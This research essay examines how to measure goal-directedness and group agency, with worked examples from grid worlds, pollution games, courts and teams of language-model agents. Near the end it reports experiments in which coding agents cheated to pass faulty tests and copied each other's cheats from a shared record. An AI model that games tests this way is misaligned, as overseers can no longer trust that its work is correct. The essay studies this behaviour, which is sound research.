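Doubling every utility or adding a constant to all of them doesn't change the score. The score is zero for any goal that the system can't affect, so unlike the causal definition, it doesn't need a separate rule to exclude constant utility functions. One drawback is that a mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 1 bit, since its behaviour can be predicted just as well from the cheese's position. MacDermott and colleagues suggest making the score negative when the system does worse than chance, but they don't do this in their own calculations.

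### When nobody knows the goal

Often we don't know what a system might want. We can then calculate the score for every utility function in some class and take the highest. We only need to name the variables that the system might care about. If the only variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three utility functions to try, because the mouse can want the cheese, want to avoid it, or not care. For larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust the network step by step to raise the score.

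The score depends heavily on the choice of variables. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, so the paper advises against measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. If the chosen variables leave out what the system is actually pursuing, its score may be misleadingly low.

If a system affects a later variable only through an earlier one, its score for the earlier variable is provably at least as high as its score for the later one. Suppose the software team affects revenue only through its releases. It will then score at least as high for releases as for revenue, even if it responds only to revenue. This helps someone who wants early evidence of a long-term goal, because the evidence will already appear in the scores for earlier variables. But it also means that a high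 score for releases doesn't show whether the team wants them for their own sake. To find out, an experimenter still has to break the link between releases and revenue.

### Tests in a grid world

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent must get from one corner to another without falling off a cliff that runs between them. The agent gains 10 for being on the goal square, loses 10 for being on the cliff and loses 1 elsewhere. In 30% of moves, wind blows it one square further towards the cliff.

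In one experiment they made the goal easier by adding more goal squares, and measured the best policy each time.

| Goal squares | Score for the true goal | Score with the goal unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When more policies reach the goal, reaching it is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it, so the score for the true goal mostly falls. The agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its path better than the true utility function does. This keeps the score high when the goal is unknown.

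A search over many goals should score at least as high as the true goal alone, provided the true goal is among them. But with one goal square, the search scored 34.3 and the true goal scored 37.8, so the search must have missed the best utility function. MacDermott and colleagues note that their algorithm gives only a lower bound. If an AI group's goal is unknown, a low score might therefore mean that the group has no goal or that the search didn't find it.

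The other experiment made the agent less competent. When it chose 10% of its moves at random, its score for the true goal was only 2.4, though the score with the goal unknown was still 26.1. The true-goal score was probably so low because serious mistakes are less likely than minor ones under the rules in the family, while this agent was as likely to move at random at the edge of the cliff as anywhere else. With half of its moves random, the two scores were 0.2 and 2.9. So a group that pursues a goal clumsily can score almost as low as one with no goal. Tests of language models have the same problem, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that repeated failure may reflect limited ability rather than the absence of a goal.

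### Scoring a joint decision

One can apply MacDermott and colleagues' measure to a group by treating the group's joint action as one decision, although they don't discuss groups. For example, suppose two members each choose 0 or 1, and the proposed goal is for their choices to match. Each chooses 0 half the time, but they always choose the same number.

We can measure the first member alone by treating the second as part of its surroundings. Whichever number the first member picks, the second picks the same number half the time, so every rule has the same expected utility. The most random of these rules is a coin toss, so the first member scores 0 bits. The second member also scores 0 bits, for the same reason.

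Merging the two choices gives a single decision with four options. The best prediction from the family gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) a probability of 1/2 each, while a uniform guess gives every pair 1/4. The score is log₂(1/2) − log₂(1/4) = 1 bit. Knowing that the goal is to match doesn't help predict either member's choice on its own, but it rules out two of the four pairs.

The score falls quickly if they match less reliably.

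| How often they match | Score of each member | Score of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 90% of the time | 0 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 75% of the time | 0 bits | 0.19 bits |
| Half the time | 0 bits | 0 bits |

Even if we list the two choices as separate decisions of one agent, every rule in the family chooses the two numbers independently when neither choice has any inputs. Such rules can't represent a pair that always matches but is otherwise unpredictable, so the score is still 0.

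The members' scores of zero depend on what the graph contains. The members must have some way to match, such as a random seed that both can read. If the modeller includes the seed as a variable that each member observes, copying it is the only way to match a partner who also copies it, so each member scores 1 bit on its own. A gap between the group's score and its members' scores may therefore show only that the modeller left out the signal that coordinates them.

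Scores for groups of different sizes aren't comparable either. If ten members always all choose the same number, the group scores 9 bits, because only two of the 1,024 possible outcomes remain. Yet its members don't match each other any more perfectly than the pair does. One could divide each score by the highest possible score for that goal, which gives 1 for both groups.

Rajcic and Søgaard object to using this measure when agents respond to one another. In their example, two mice look for the same cheese, and each reacts to the other's move as it makes its own. The graph then contains a loop, and neither mouse can be scored without a theory of how each reasons about the other. They conclude that mutual influence makes goal-directedness intractable to measure. Merging the mice's moves into a single decision removes the loop, but the number of joint actions grows quickly with group size: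 ten members with four options each have more than a million. Merging also hides how the members came to act together.

### Telling coordination from coincidence

Two members might match because their separate habits happen to agree. Riedl shows how to check for this by scrambling the data. In the experiments, each agent in a group of ten language-model agents proposed a whole number, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate, and after each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all corrected in the same way, the group overshot, so they did best when they took on different roles.

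Riedl measured how much the agents' guesses jointly revealed about the group's next result beyond what they revealed separately. For comparison, Riedl repeated the calculation on records scrambled in two ways. One mixed up which agent had made which guess, and the other shifted each agent's record in time, which preserves the agent's habits but breaks its coordination with the others. Groups showed some joint structure under every prompt, but they settled into stable roles that served the goal only when their agents had personas and were instructed to think about what the others might do.

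The same check works for the matching pair. If we compare the first member's choice in each round with the second member's choice in the previous round, the choices match only half the time and the score drops to 0. If both members had chosen 0 every time, shifting the record this way would have changed nothing.

Scrambling can't show that matching is the pair's goal. Two programs that copy the same random seed pass this check and score 1 bit, even if they would keep copying it whatever the consequences. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure describes behaviour only in the conditions where it was observed. They suggest that calculating the measure under interventions might fix this, but leave that to future work.

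As with the single member that copied a signal, rewarding mismatches would distinguish members that want the reward from programs that only copy the seed, provided both members learn of the change. The ordinary score for the new goal is 1 bit whether the pair switches or keeps matching, because perfect failure scores as high as perfect success. If results worse than chance are given a minus sign, the pair that switches scores 1 bit and the pair that keeps matching scores −1 bit.

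## What a positive result does and does not show

A group passes the test if a valid simpler model has one agent in place of the group's members. How much a pass tells us about the group depends on the utility function the tester gave that agent, because some utility functions fit any behaviour.

### Passing with a constant utility function

Anything counts as an agent if it is assigned a constant utility function, so Jørgensen and colleagues added the non-triviality condition. It requires two contexts in which the candidate behaves differently after observing the same things.

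This condition requires only that the candidate behave differently in different contexts, and the utility function doesn't have to explain the difference. For example, a program could scramble a description of its circumstances into a random-looking number and use the number to pick a decision rule. Its behaviour would then vary with context, and with a constant utility function each of its rules would be a best response. The program would therefore meet the published definition of a non-trivial agent, although it wouldn't be trying to achieve anything.

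A stricter condition could rule out constant utility functions. It would require two contexts, in each of which the candidate's rule earns a higher expected utility than the rule it uses in the other context would. The mouse on the icy floor meets this condition if its goal is cheese, because the better direction changes when the cheese moves.

Under the stricter condition, some behaviour doesn't fit any goal. Suppose there is no ice and the cheese is on the right with probability *q*. For any fixed utility function that depends on where the mouse ends up and whether it gets the cheese, the advantage of going right over going left is a straight-line function of *q*, so it can change sign only once. If a mouse goes right when *q* is 0.6, left when it is 0.7 and right again when it is 0.9, the only utility functions that fit are those for which its choice never matters.

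### Working out a goal from behaviour

The same problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where researchers try to infer an agent's reward function from its behavior. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the true reward as "fundamentally unidentifiable" when researchers observe the agent in only one fixed environment.

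In the original set-up, the mouse goes right, which fits all four of the goals below, so this behaviour alone does not show which goal it has. Changing the set-up can help distinguish them. The table shows what a mouse with each goal would do if someone reversed the effect of the ice, moved the cheese to the left, or did both.

| Supposed goal | Original set-up | Ice reversed | Cheese moved | Both |
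|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the cheese | Right | Left | Left | Right |
| Being on the right | Right | Left | Right | Left |
| Choosing right | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Nothing (constant utility) | Either | Either | Either | Either |

If the mouse goes left after each of the two single changes, only the first and last goals remain possible, and no experiment can rule out the last one.

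Amin and Singh prove that if the experimenter can freely choose how actions lead to states, a small number of experiments recovers the reward as fully as theory allows. They also prove that if the experimenter must choose from a fixed list of environments, picking the most informative one at each step does nearly as well as the best strategy.

Other work shows that a few environments can be enough. According to *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), two typically suffice if they differ in how actions lead to states and in how much the agent discounts the future. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reaches a similar result for several experts with the same reward in different environments. It notes that one could instead observe a single expert adapting as its environment changes, which amounts to a series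 of mechanism interventions. But it proves that the reward can remain unidentifiable when there are exogenous variables, which the agent's actions don't affect.

These theorems assume that the agent is pursuing some reward, but for a group, that is what the test is meant to establish. The 2021 theorem is still useful because, under its conditions, either no reward explains the behaviour in both environments or only one does, up to an added constant. A tester could therefore use two environments to work out what reward a group would have to be pursuing, and a third to check whether its behaviour fits that reward.

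The tester also has to fix the rationality relation, because a mouse that always picks the *worst* option according to a utility function that penalises getting cheese behaves exactly like a mouse that wants cheese and picks the best option.

### Limits on the utility function and the translation

Jørgensen and colleagues leave it to each application to set most of the limits on the modeller's choices. If an application sets none, a positive result may reflect those choices more than the group's behaviour.

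Most importantly, the tester should choose the utility function before the decisive experiments and keep it the same throughout. In the simulation of countries voting on pollution, a tester who could reset each country's taste for pollution after every intervention could explain any result. If an intervention is supposed to change what a group wants, as a tax might, the tester should say in advance by how much.

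A positive result also shows less if the utility function can reward the group's own action, because a script that always releases software on Friday can then count as having the goal of releasing software on Friday. The test is more informative if the utility depends only on named outcomes that the group affects through its actions.

The translated interventions should also include some that make the group's current behaviour a bad way to reach its supposed goal. Without such interventions, the clockwork mouse and the signal-copying program can both look like agents. Finally, each part of the simpler model should depend only on its counterpart in the detailed one, so that an event in one country can't change another country's tastes.

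### Rivals that maximise something together

Even with these limits, a group can pass the test in a surprising way. The following case uses the pollution game from Jørgensen and colleagues' paper, though the case itself isn't in the paper. It treats each country as a single decision-maker and tests whether rival countries together count as one agent.

Each country's utility is *Aq* − *Bq*² − *DQ*², where *q* is its own pollution and *Q* is the total. Dividing a country's utility by its own *D* doesn't change which choice is best for it, and gives

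(*Aq* − *Bq*²)/*D* − *Q*².

The last term is now the same for every country. We can therefore define a single function for the whole group:

Φ = Σ (*Aq* − *Bq*²)/*D* − *Q*²

The sum runs over the countries, each with its own *A*, *B*, *D* and *q*. If one country changes its pollution, the other countries' terms stay the same, so Φ changes by exactly that country's change in utility divided by its *D*. A country that makes itself better off therefore always raises Φ. Game theorists call a function like this a weighted potential.

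If every *B* and *D* is positive, Φ has a single peak, and that peak is the only point where no country wants to change its pollution. The countries' equilibrium is therefore the choice a single agent with utility function Φ would make.

If two countries have *A* = *B* = 1 and *D* = 0.1, each pollutes 0.417 in equilibrium, but both would be better off if each polluted 0.357.

| Pollution of each country | Utility of each country | Φ |
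|---|---|---|
| 0.417 (equilibrium) | 0.1736 | 4.17 |
| 0.357 (best for both) | 0.1786 | 4.08 |

We can see what this single agent wants by writing Φ in terms of the countries' utilities. With *n* countries,

Φ = Σ *U*/*D* + (*n* − 1)*Q*².

For the two countries this is 10*U*₁ + 10*U*₂ + *Q*². The agent cares about both countries' utility, but it also likes pollution for its own sake. Each country dislikes pollution in total, so the group acts as if it had a goal that no country holds, and both countries are worse off as a result.

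### Which variables the result needs

Whether the two countries pass depends on the variables in the model. Suppose the model contains only the two pollution levels. If *A* in the first country falls to 0.8, the countries move from 0.417 each to 0.325 and 0.425. In this model, a single agent's utility could depend only on the pollution levels. If its utility function were fixed, it could make both joint choices only if it were indifferent between them, so the countries could pass only in the trivial sense.

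The model therefore needs variables for each country's utility and for the total pollution in the air. Jørgensen and colleagues' simpler model already has a utility node with one number for each country. With these variables, Φ is a fixed function of the outcomes. A change in *A* or *B* alters how emissions affect utility, much as the ice alters how the mouse's choice affects its position. The *D*s must either stay fixed or be included in the model, because they determine each country's weight.

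The two countries then count as one non-trivial agent and meet the stricter condition. The one-agent model also predicts correctly in cases where the definition doesn't require it to. For example, if someone holds the second country's pollution at 0.2, an agent maximising Φ would set the first country's to 0.436, the same level the first country would choose for itself.

Economists have studied a similar question about firms. In *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?*, Slade (1994) asks whether a few selfish rivals can act as if they were one agent maximising a "fictitious" objective, and derives the exact conditions under which the equilibria of a game look the same as the solutions to a single maximisation problem.

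Many games have no potential. In the coin game where one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ, the loser can always win by turning over their own coin. After four such turns, two by each player, the coins are back where they started. A potential would have to rise at every turn but end at its original value, which is impossible. Even when a game has a potential, that doesn't guarantee the group will maximise it. When two members share a payoff, that payoff is a potential, but they can get stuck at an equilibrium where it is below its maximum.

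### Whether this refutes the definition

Most people wouldn't say that two countries harming each other with pollution are acting together. The countries needn't communicate, and neither would endorse the goal the model assigns to them. One could therefore take the case as a counterexample to the definition.

Jørgensen and colleagues could accept the result. On their view, the countries count as an agent because treating them as one predicts what they will do. They "do not claim that this is all that there is" to agency as philosophers understand it. They also suggest that members of an effective team may have different objectives, such as buyers and sellers in a market, or flowers and their pollinators.

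How far those predictions extend is a separate matter, and we can check it with interventions that played no part in constructing Φ.

| Intervention | Prediction from two separate countries | Prediction from one agent maximising Φ |
|---|---|---|
| Filters remove half of all emissions before they reach the air | Each emits 0.476 | Each emits 0.476 |
| Someone offers a binding treaty that limits each country to 0.357 | Both gain by signing | The agent refuses, since Φ would fall |

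The models give the same prediction about the filters but different predictions about the treaty. An agent that valued pollution for its own sake would turn the treaty down, but each country would gain by signing it. If both sign, the countries no longer act as if they were maximising Φ. The treaty maximises the sum of their utilities, so the group would now appear to have a different goal.

I think this shows how little the definition claims, and doesn't refute it.

 

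A mouse that wants cheese will still want it in a new maze, but the countries' joint goal depends on the options they have. The claim that they are one agent holds when their tastes or the air change, but not when a change lets them make binding agreements.

AI agents that share a server could overload it as if they valued congestion, if each gains from using it and slows it down for the others. A safety team told that the agents had a "group goal" might search their messages for a plan and find none. It would do better to charge for use of the server or let the agents agree on quotas.

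### Groups with beliefs and preferences

Philosophers often require more of a group agent. Christian List and Philip Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011) sets three conditions, which *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarises. An agent must have representations of the world, such as beliefs, and motivations, such as preferences, and it must be able to process both and act on them. List and Pettit argue that companies, trade unions, governments, churches and universities can meet these conditions.

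The two polluting countries probably don't form a collective agent. Each government knows its own preferences and can observe the total pollution, but nothing in the system compares joint plans or combines the two countries' gains. A country that uses Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting has a better claim to being a collective agent, because it combines its citizens' reported preferences before it chooses.

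A group that forms beliefs by voting faces what Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, calls the discursive dilemma, which generalizes a paradox from legal theory. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
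|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority opinions contradict one another. The court can avoid this by voting only on the first two questions and deriving the verdict from the answers. It then finds the defendant liable, although two of the three judges disagree. Pettit argues that any group with avowed purposes will face this dilemma and must resolve it by making its collective judgments consistent. He concludes that such groups are intentional subjects in their own right.

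This court can fail the causal test even though it arguably has beliefs, a purpose and a way of acting on them. Suppose the judges apply the law to the evidence in the same way whatever the consequences of their rulings. Their decision rules are then fixed, so the court isn't a non-trivial agent in any strong abstraction that keeps the law and the evidence as inputs. The polluting countries, by contrast, pass the test without meeting List and Pettit's conditions.

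The judges may also vote strategically. Judge 2 thinks the defendant isn't liable, and can get that verdict by insincerely voting that there was no valid contract. Judge 3 already votes that way, so the court finds that there was no contract, although two of its three members believe there was one. Anyone who took this finding as the court's sincere belief would misunderstand how it came about. A causal game handles such cases well because it represents each judge's vote as a response to the voting procedure and to the other judges. If the court voted directly on liability, judge 2 would have no reason to vote insincerely.

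List and Pettit's conditions can still help someone who cares only about prediction. A group that stores its preferences and works out how to satisfy them can work this out again when it gets new options. If such a group valued pollution, it would probably turn down the treaty. Evidence about how a group reaches its decisions can help us judge whether it will keep pursuing its apparent goal after an untested change.

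### Whether anyone can measure goal-directedness

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that a positive result reveals any fact about the group. They argue that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a system fits the model someone has chosen for it. If we may attribute goals whenever doing so helps us predict behaviour, several different attributions can be equally valid.

Some of the examples concern goals that an agent can't affect. In one, a mouse ends up in a black hole whichever way it turns, so nobody can tell whether it is seeking the black hole or moving at random. In another, the mouse may be looking for cheese in a maze that has none. These examples are a problem for measures that use behaviour in a single environment. The causal definition also covers what the mouse would do in other contexts, so an experimenter can put cheese in the maze, or make the black hole avoidable, and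 see how its behaviour changes.

The objection about the level of detail in a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs towards cheese might want that particular piece or any cheese, and might want to eat it now or keep it for later. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin. Adding a condition to any goal produces a more specific one.

An experiment can separate two such goals if they would produce different behaviour in a situation the experimenter can create. For example, the experimenter can swap the piece of cheese for another and see whether the mouse still wants it. But no finite set of experiments can rule out every more specific goal. A positive result therefore supports a family of goals that would all produce the same behaviour in the tests so far, and a tester should report which alternatives the experiments ruled out.

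Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside the system would settle the matter. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that many different sets of weights can serve the same goal. This is limited evidence about modern AI systems, since the networks were tiny and the classifiers used only raw weights, not the networks' activity.

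Rajcic and Søgaard accept that attributing goals can be useful, provided that researchers state their modelling assumptions and apply measurement methods only in suitable settings. Researchers who use the causal test already have to state their assumptions, because the results depend on the variables, interventions and time scale they choose.

Once those choices are fixed, a tester can objectively measure how well each model predicts the results of new interventions. Before offering the treaty, the tester can write down that the one-agent model predicts a refusal and the two-country model predicts two signatures. People who disagree about whether a group can really have a goal can still agree on which prediction came true. The filters would be a poor test, because both models predict the same emissions.

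Rajcic and Søgaard propose simulating groups of agents in realistic settings and watching how their behaviour changes under different constraints. This fits well with the causal approach, since a simulation lets an experimenter make changes that would be expensive or dangerous in the real world. They acknowledge that people keep finding new ways to use AI agents, which is a problem for both approaches. A group might pass every test in today's simulations and then meet a situation, such as the offer of a treaty, in which the one-agent model no longer predicts the group's behaviour.

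## Applying the test to a network of language-model agents

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have applied the abstraction test to a group of language-model agents. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest doing so, but they simulate only countries of voters. A tester could run a small version with methods researchers already use to study groups of agents.

### A procedure

1. Name a candidate goal for the group, in terms of outcomes that its members' actions affect.
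2. Change how their joint actions affect those outcomes, and leave everything else alone.
3. Let the news reach the members through their normal channels, as facts without advice.
4. Once behaviour has settled, record what the members do together over many runs from the same starting state.
5. Compare the results with the predictions of three models: one with a single agent, one with several agents and one with no agents.

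The tester should write down the predictions in advance and test them on changes not used to fit the models. Changing only one thing at a time can be difficult. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) notes that studies of groups of agents often vary roles, voting, memory and the language models' ability together, which makes it hard to tell which change made the difference.

Suppose each member of the three-agent software team can run an extra check before passing on its work. A check lowers the member's own score by 2 points and earns the team some points, which the three share equally. The candidate goal is the highest total score.

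| What checks bring the team | One agent | Several agents, each pursuing its own score | No agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point per check | Nobody checks | Nobody checks | No change |
| 3 points per check | All check | Nobody checks | No change |
| 9 points per check | All check | All check | No change |
| 12 points in total, but only if all three check | All check | Either all check or nobody does | No change |

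A member who runs a check gives up 2 points. In the 3-point condition, the check earns the team 3 points, but the member who ran it gets only 1 point back. In the 12-point condition, each member gets 4 points back if all three check, but a member who checks alone gets nothing back.

Language models don't behave the same way every time, so the predictions have to be probabilities. Both models with agents make the same predictions for the 1-point and 9-point conditions, so the tester can use those runs to estimate how reliable the team is without favouring either model. Suppose the share of runs in which all three members check is 20% at 1 point and 80% at 9 points. For the 3-point condition, the one-agent model then predicts 80% and the several-agents model predicts 20%.

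The team's behaviour changed, which rules out a model in which it has a fixed habit. Another model without agents could have members check more when they read a bigger number. A straight line between the two results gives a 35% chance that all three check at 3 points. Suppose all three check in 70% of the runs. We score each model by the average base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The one-agent model scores −0.92, the straight line −1.25 and the several-agents model −1.72, so the one-agent model predicts best.

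### Reading the results

If all three members check in nearly every run of the 3-point and 12-point conditions, but not at 1 point, the team behaves as one agent whose goal is the total score. This conclusion applies only to changes of this kind. If they check at 9 points but not at 3, each is probably trying to raise its own score.

The members might also check at 3 points, but in the 12-point condition all check in some runs and none in others. In that case, they probably share the goal but cannot coordinate reliably, and the one-agent model fails. The test needs the 12-point condition because, when the benefit of each check does not depend on the others, members who each care about the total do exactly what a single agent would do.

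If the team checks equally often in every condition, it may be following a habit, or it may not have received the news. A control notice can help detect a response to the wording alone. It could use the same words but say that each check now brings 9 points to some *other* team. If the members check more after reading it, their own team's total score doesn't explain the change.

Agreement among members isn't by itself evidence for the one-agent model. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* describes an experiment in which each agent began with one of two arbitrary options, saw everyone else's choice and chose again. Most of the ten language models tended to adopt the more popular option, although nobody told them to agree and they had no memory of earlier rounds. A fixed rule of copying the majority is enough to predict this behavior, without assuming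 a goal.

### What it would cost

The number of runs depends on how small a change the tester wants to detect. Suppose a joint choice occurs in 50% of runs before a change and 70% after it. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the shift, each condition needs

*n* = [1.96 √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 √(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3)]² / 0.2² ≈ 93 runs.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk, the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance, and 0.6 is the average of the two rates. Detecting a shift from 50% to 90% would take about 20 runs per condition, while detecting a shift from 50% to 60% would take about 390.

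The four conditions in the table and the control notice therefore take 5 × 93 = 465 runs. The three members' choices in one run count as a single observation, because the members influence each other.

Drawing the whole mechanised graph by experiment takes far more runs. With 20 mechanism variables there are 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs. Comparing two conditions for each pair takes 380 × 2 × 93 = 70,680 runs, and that covers only one setting of the other variables. More comparisons also make false alarms more likely. A threshold strict enough to make even one false alarm unlikely requires about 260 runs per condition, or nearly 200,000 in total.

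The tester can easily reduce the number of runs by comparing all 19 possible causes of a given variable with the same unchanged runs. This leaves 400 conditions instead of 760, which take 37,200 runs in total.

Merging variables reduces the number of runs more. A tester could treat each member's prompt, memory and tools as one mechanism. Using 5 variables instead of 20 leaves 20 ordered pairs and 3,720 runs. However, the members' rules must stay separate. The tester also can no longer tell whether a member adapted through its memory or its prompt.

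### Building the game from simulations

Another way to reduce the work is empirical game-theoretic analysis, which treats each complete strategy as a single option. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys two decades of this research. Researchers pick a short list of strategies, simulate combinations of them, and estimate each player's average payoff. They then solve the resulting game, and often add new strategies and repeat.

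For the software team, the strategies might be "always check", "check risky changes" and "never check". Three members choosing among three strategies can produce 27 combinations. If the members are interchangeable, only the number using each strategy matters, which leaves 10 combinations. Researchers at IBM used this approach around 2002 for markets with up to twenty agents and three strategies. With twenty agents, it reduces about 3.5 billion combinations to 231.

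The tester can read both models' predictions from the finished table of payoffs. The one-agent model predicts the combination with the highest total, and the several-agents model predicts the combinations from which no member would gain by switching. If a change affects only how outcomes turn into points, the tester can recalculate both predictions from the recorded outcomes and needs new runs only to check them.

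Wellman and colleagues stress that such a game is only a model. The simulator may be inaccurate, the estimated payoffs are noisy, and the list leaves out most possible strategies. An equilibrium among the listed strategies may disappear when someone adds another. For language models, it also matters who chooses the strategies. If an engineer picks each member's standing instructions, the equilibrium describes engineers who respond to payoffs, and the members may not respond to payoffs at all.

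### The closest experiment so far

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) come closest to this procedure because they changed the stakes of a joint action and recorded how groups responded. In their game, six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool ends below 120 units, a disaster destroys everyone's remaining units with probability *p*.

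If nobody contributes, each player expects to keep 40(1 − *p*) units. If each contributes 20, the pool reaches its target and everyone keeps 20. A single agent that wanted the highest total would therefore contribute nothing when *p* is below 1/2 and bring the pool to exactly 120 when *p* is above 1/2.

By contrast, in groups of six copies of one model, four of the five models contributed about 20 units per player at every positive level of risk. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk, although this could only lose them money. With Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 99.7% of players contributed exactly 2 units in every round, so a fixed rule predicts their behaviour almost perfectly.

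The researchers then rewrote the prompt in neutral language and added that "the only thing that matters to you is your own final cash payoff".

| Average contribution per player | No risk, original prompt | No risk, goal stated | *p* = 0.1, goal stated | *p* = 0.9, goal stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
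| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and the fair share at high risk. Strong risk aversion could explain why Claude and Gemini contributed 20 units at *p* = 0.1, but not why they contributed the same amount under the original prompt when there was no risk.

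Even GPT-5.6 Luna's results wouldn't show that the group was one agent. Huynh and colleagues prove that when *p* is below 1/2, the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute, and that when *p* is above 1/2, six equal contributions of 20 are an equilibrium. The group's best outcome is therefore also an equilibrium among six selfish players, so the game can't distinguish one agent from several well-coordinated ones. To do that, it would need a condition like the 3-point checks, where contributing helps the group but leaves the contributor worse off.

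The study also included only ten games per condition. That was enough to show that contributions barely changed, but measuring a yes-or-no joint choice would require many more.

### Goals without groups, and groups without changed stakes

A group may fail to adapt because it isn't able to. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate ability from effort in single models. They define goal-directedness as

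(actual result − random result) / (attainable result − random result),

where the attainable result is what the model would achieve if it made full use of its abilities. If random choices give a tower 15 cm high, full use of the model's abilities would give 18 cm, and the model builds one of 16.5 cm, it scores 0.5.

Testing each part of a task separately gave an estimate of the result a model could attain. In one task, a model had to build the highest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements of their heights. Every model took fewer measurements per block when it had to build something than when it only had to estimate a height. Most models, which dated from early 2025 or before, therefore did worse than they could have. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

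The same method could work for a team. A tester could measure how well each member does its part alone, simulate the result if each did as well in the team, and compare that with what the team achieves. This would work only if the members know how to combine their parts. The method also measures pursuit of a goal set in a prompt, so it doesn't address the worry that a group might pursue a goal nobody gave it.

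A tester's changes should leave the task about as hard as before. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* found that a single agent's behaviour varied with the task's difficulty and with irrelevant cues that looked like goals, but was robust to changes that kept the difficulty the same.

Riedl studied groups, but varied the members' prompts rather than the effects of their joint actions. For each of three prompts, 200 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents tried to make their guesses add up to a hidden number. The prompts changed how the agents coordinated, but did not significantly change how often they succeeded. On one of the main measures, only about 3.5% of individual groups showed statistically significant joint structure, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The evidence comes from pooling the groups, so an overseer couldn't use this measure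 to tell whether a particular group was coordinated.

One could turn this into a causal test by rewarding the group for staying away from the hidden number. Agents that simply lower their guesses when they read "too high" would keep approaching it, while a group that wanted the reward would stop.

### Copying or deciding

Vaid ran 17 experiments, with 20,111 agents in total, on how cheating spreads between coding agents. Rejecting a cheat did little to stop cheating from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the shared record also cheated. In another, 81 of 84 agents copied a cheat from a record that labelled it as accepted, and 74 of 84 did so when the record had no labels.

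A group that had decided to cheat to gain acceptance should stop when cheating no longer gains it. Imitation seems to explain the cheating better, since other agents can learn from a cheat in the record how to pass a test that every correct solution fails. In networks of 256 agents whose records had no labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

But imitation can't explain all of the cheating. Among agents that had nothing to copy but read that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that had an empty record and weren't told this. Agents were also much more likely to copy a cheat labelled as accepted than one labelled as rejected or left unlabelled. So they responded partly to what gets accepted. This is consistent with each agent separately wanting its own work to pass, or with agents treating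 acceptance as permission. Vaid favours the second explanation.

Rejecting a cheat also doesn't reliably show whether agents care about consequences. When the labels came from the automatic tests, the system rejected honest code too, because correct solutions failed the faulty test. An agent that wanted only acceptance therefore had nothing to lose by trying the cheat. Each label described what happened to a teammate's earlier submission, but the agents could run the visible tests themselves and see that the cheat passed.

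Each agent in these experiments submitted its own solution, and nothing depended on the combination, so there was no joint outcome for a group to aim at. The results therefore give no reason to add a decision node for the group, but they don't rule out that the same agents would act together if they could gain from it.

To distinguish a group that acts as a single agent from one whose members imitate each other, a tester could have four agents each write one part of a product. The tester would tell all four that each cheat saves the team some work, and that the customer will accept the product if one agent cheats but reject it if two or more do. A single agent that wanted to save work and keep the customer would cheat in exactly one part. Agents that imitate each other would tend to cheat in all four parts or none.

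### When members believe different things

The procedure assumes that every agent learns of the change. Suppose each of the three software agents independently reads and understands the notice 80% of the time. All three then know about the change in only about 51% of runs (0.8³), so a team with a perfectly shared aim could appear to respond only half the time.

A message's effect also depends on the channel. In Vaid's experiments, an honest agent's note in the shared record, placed above its own code, barely changed how many agents copied an accepted cheat (78 of 84, against 81 without the note). A warning in the team chat cut cheating from 54 to 18 of 84 agents when the cheat had no label. Timing may explain some of this difference, because a warning was much less effective once the record showed the cheat as accepted.

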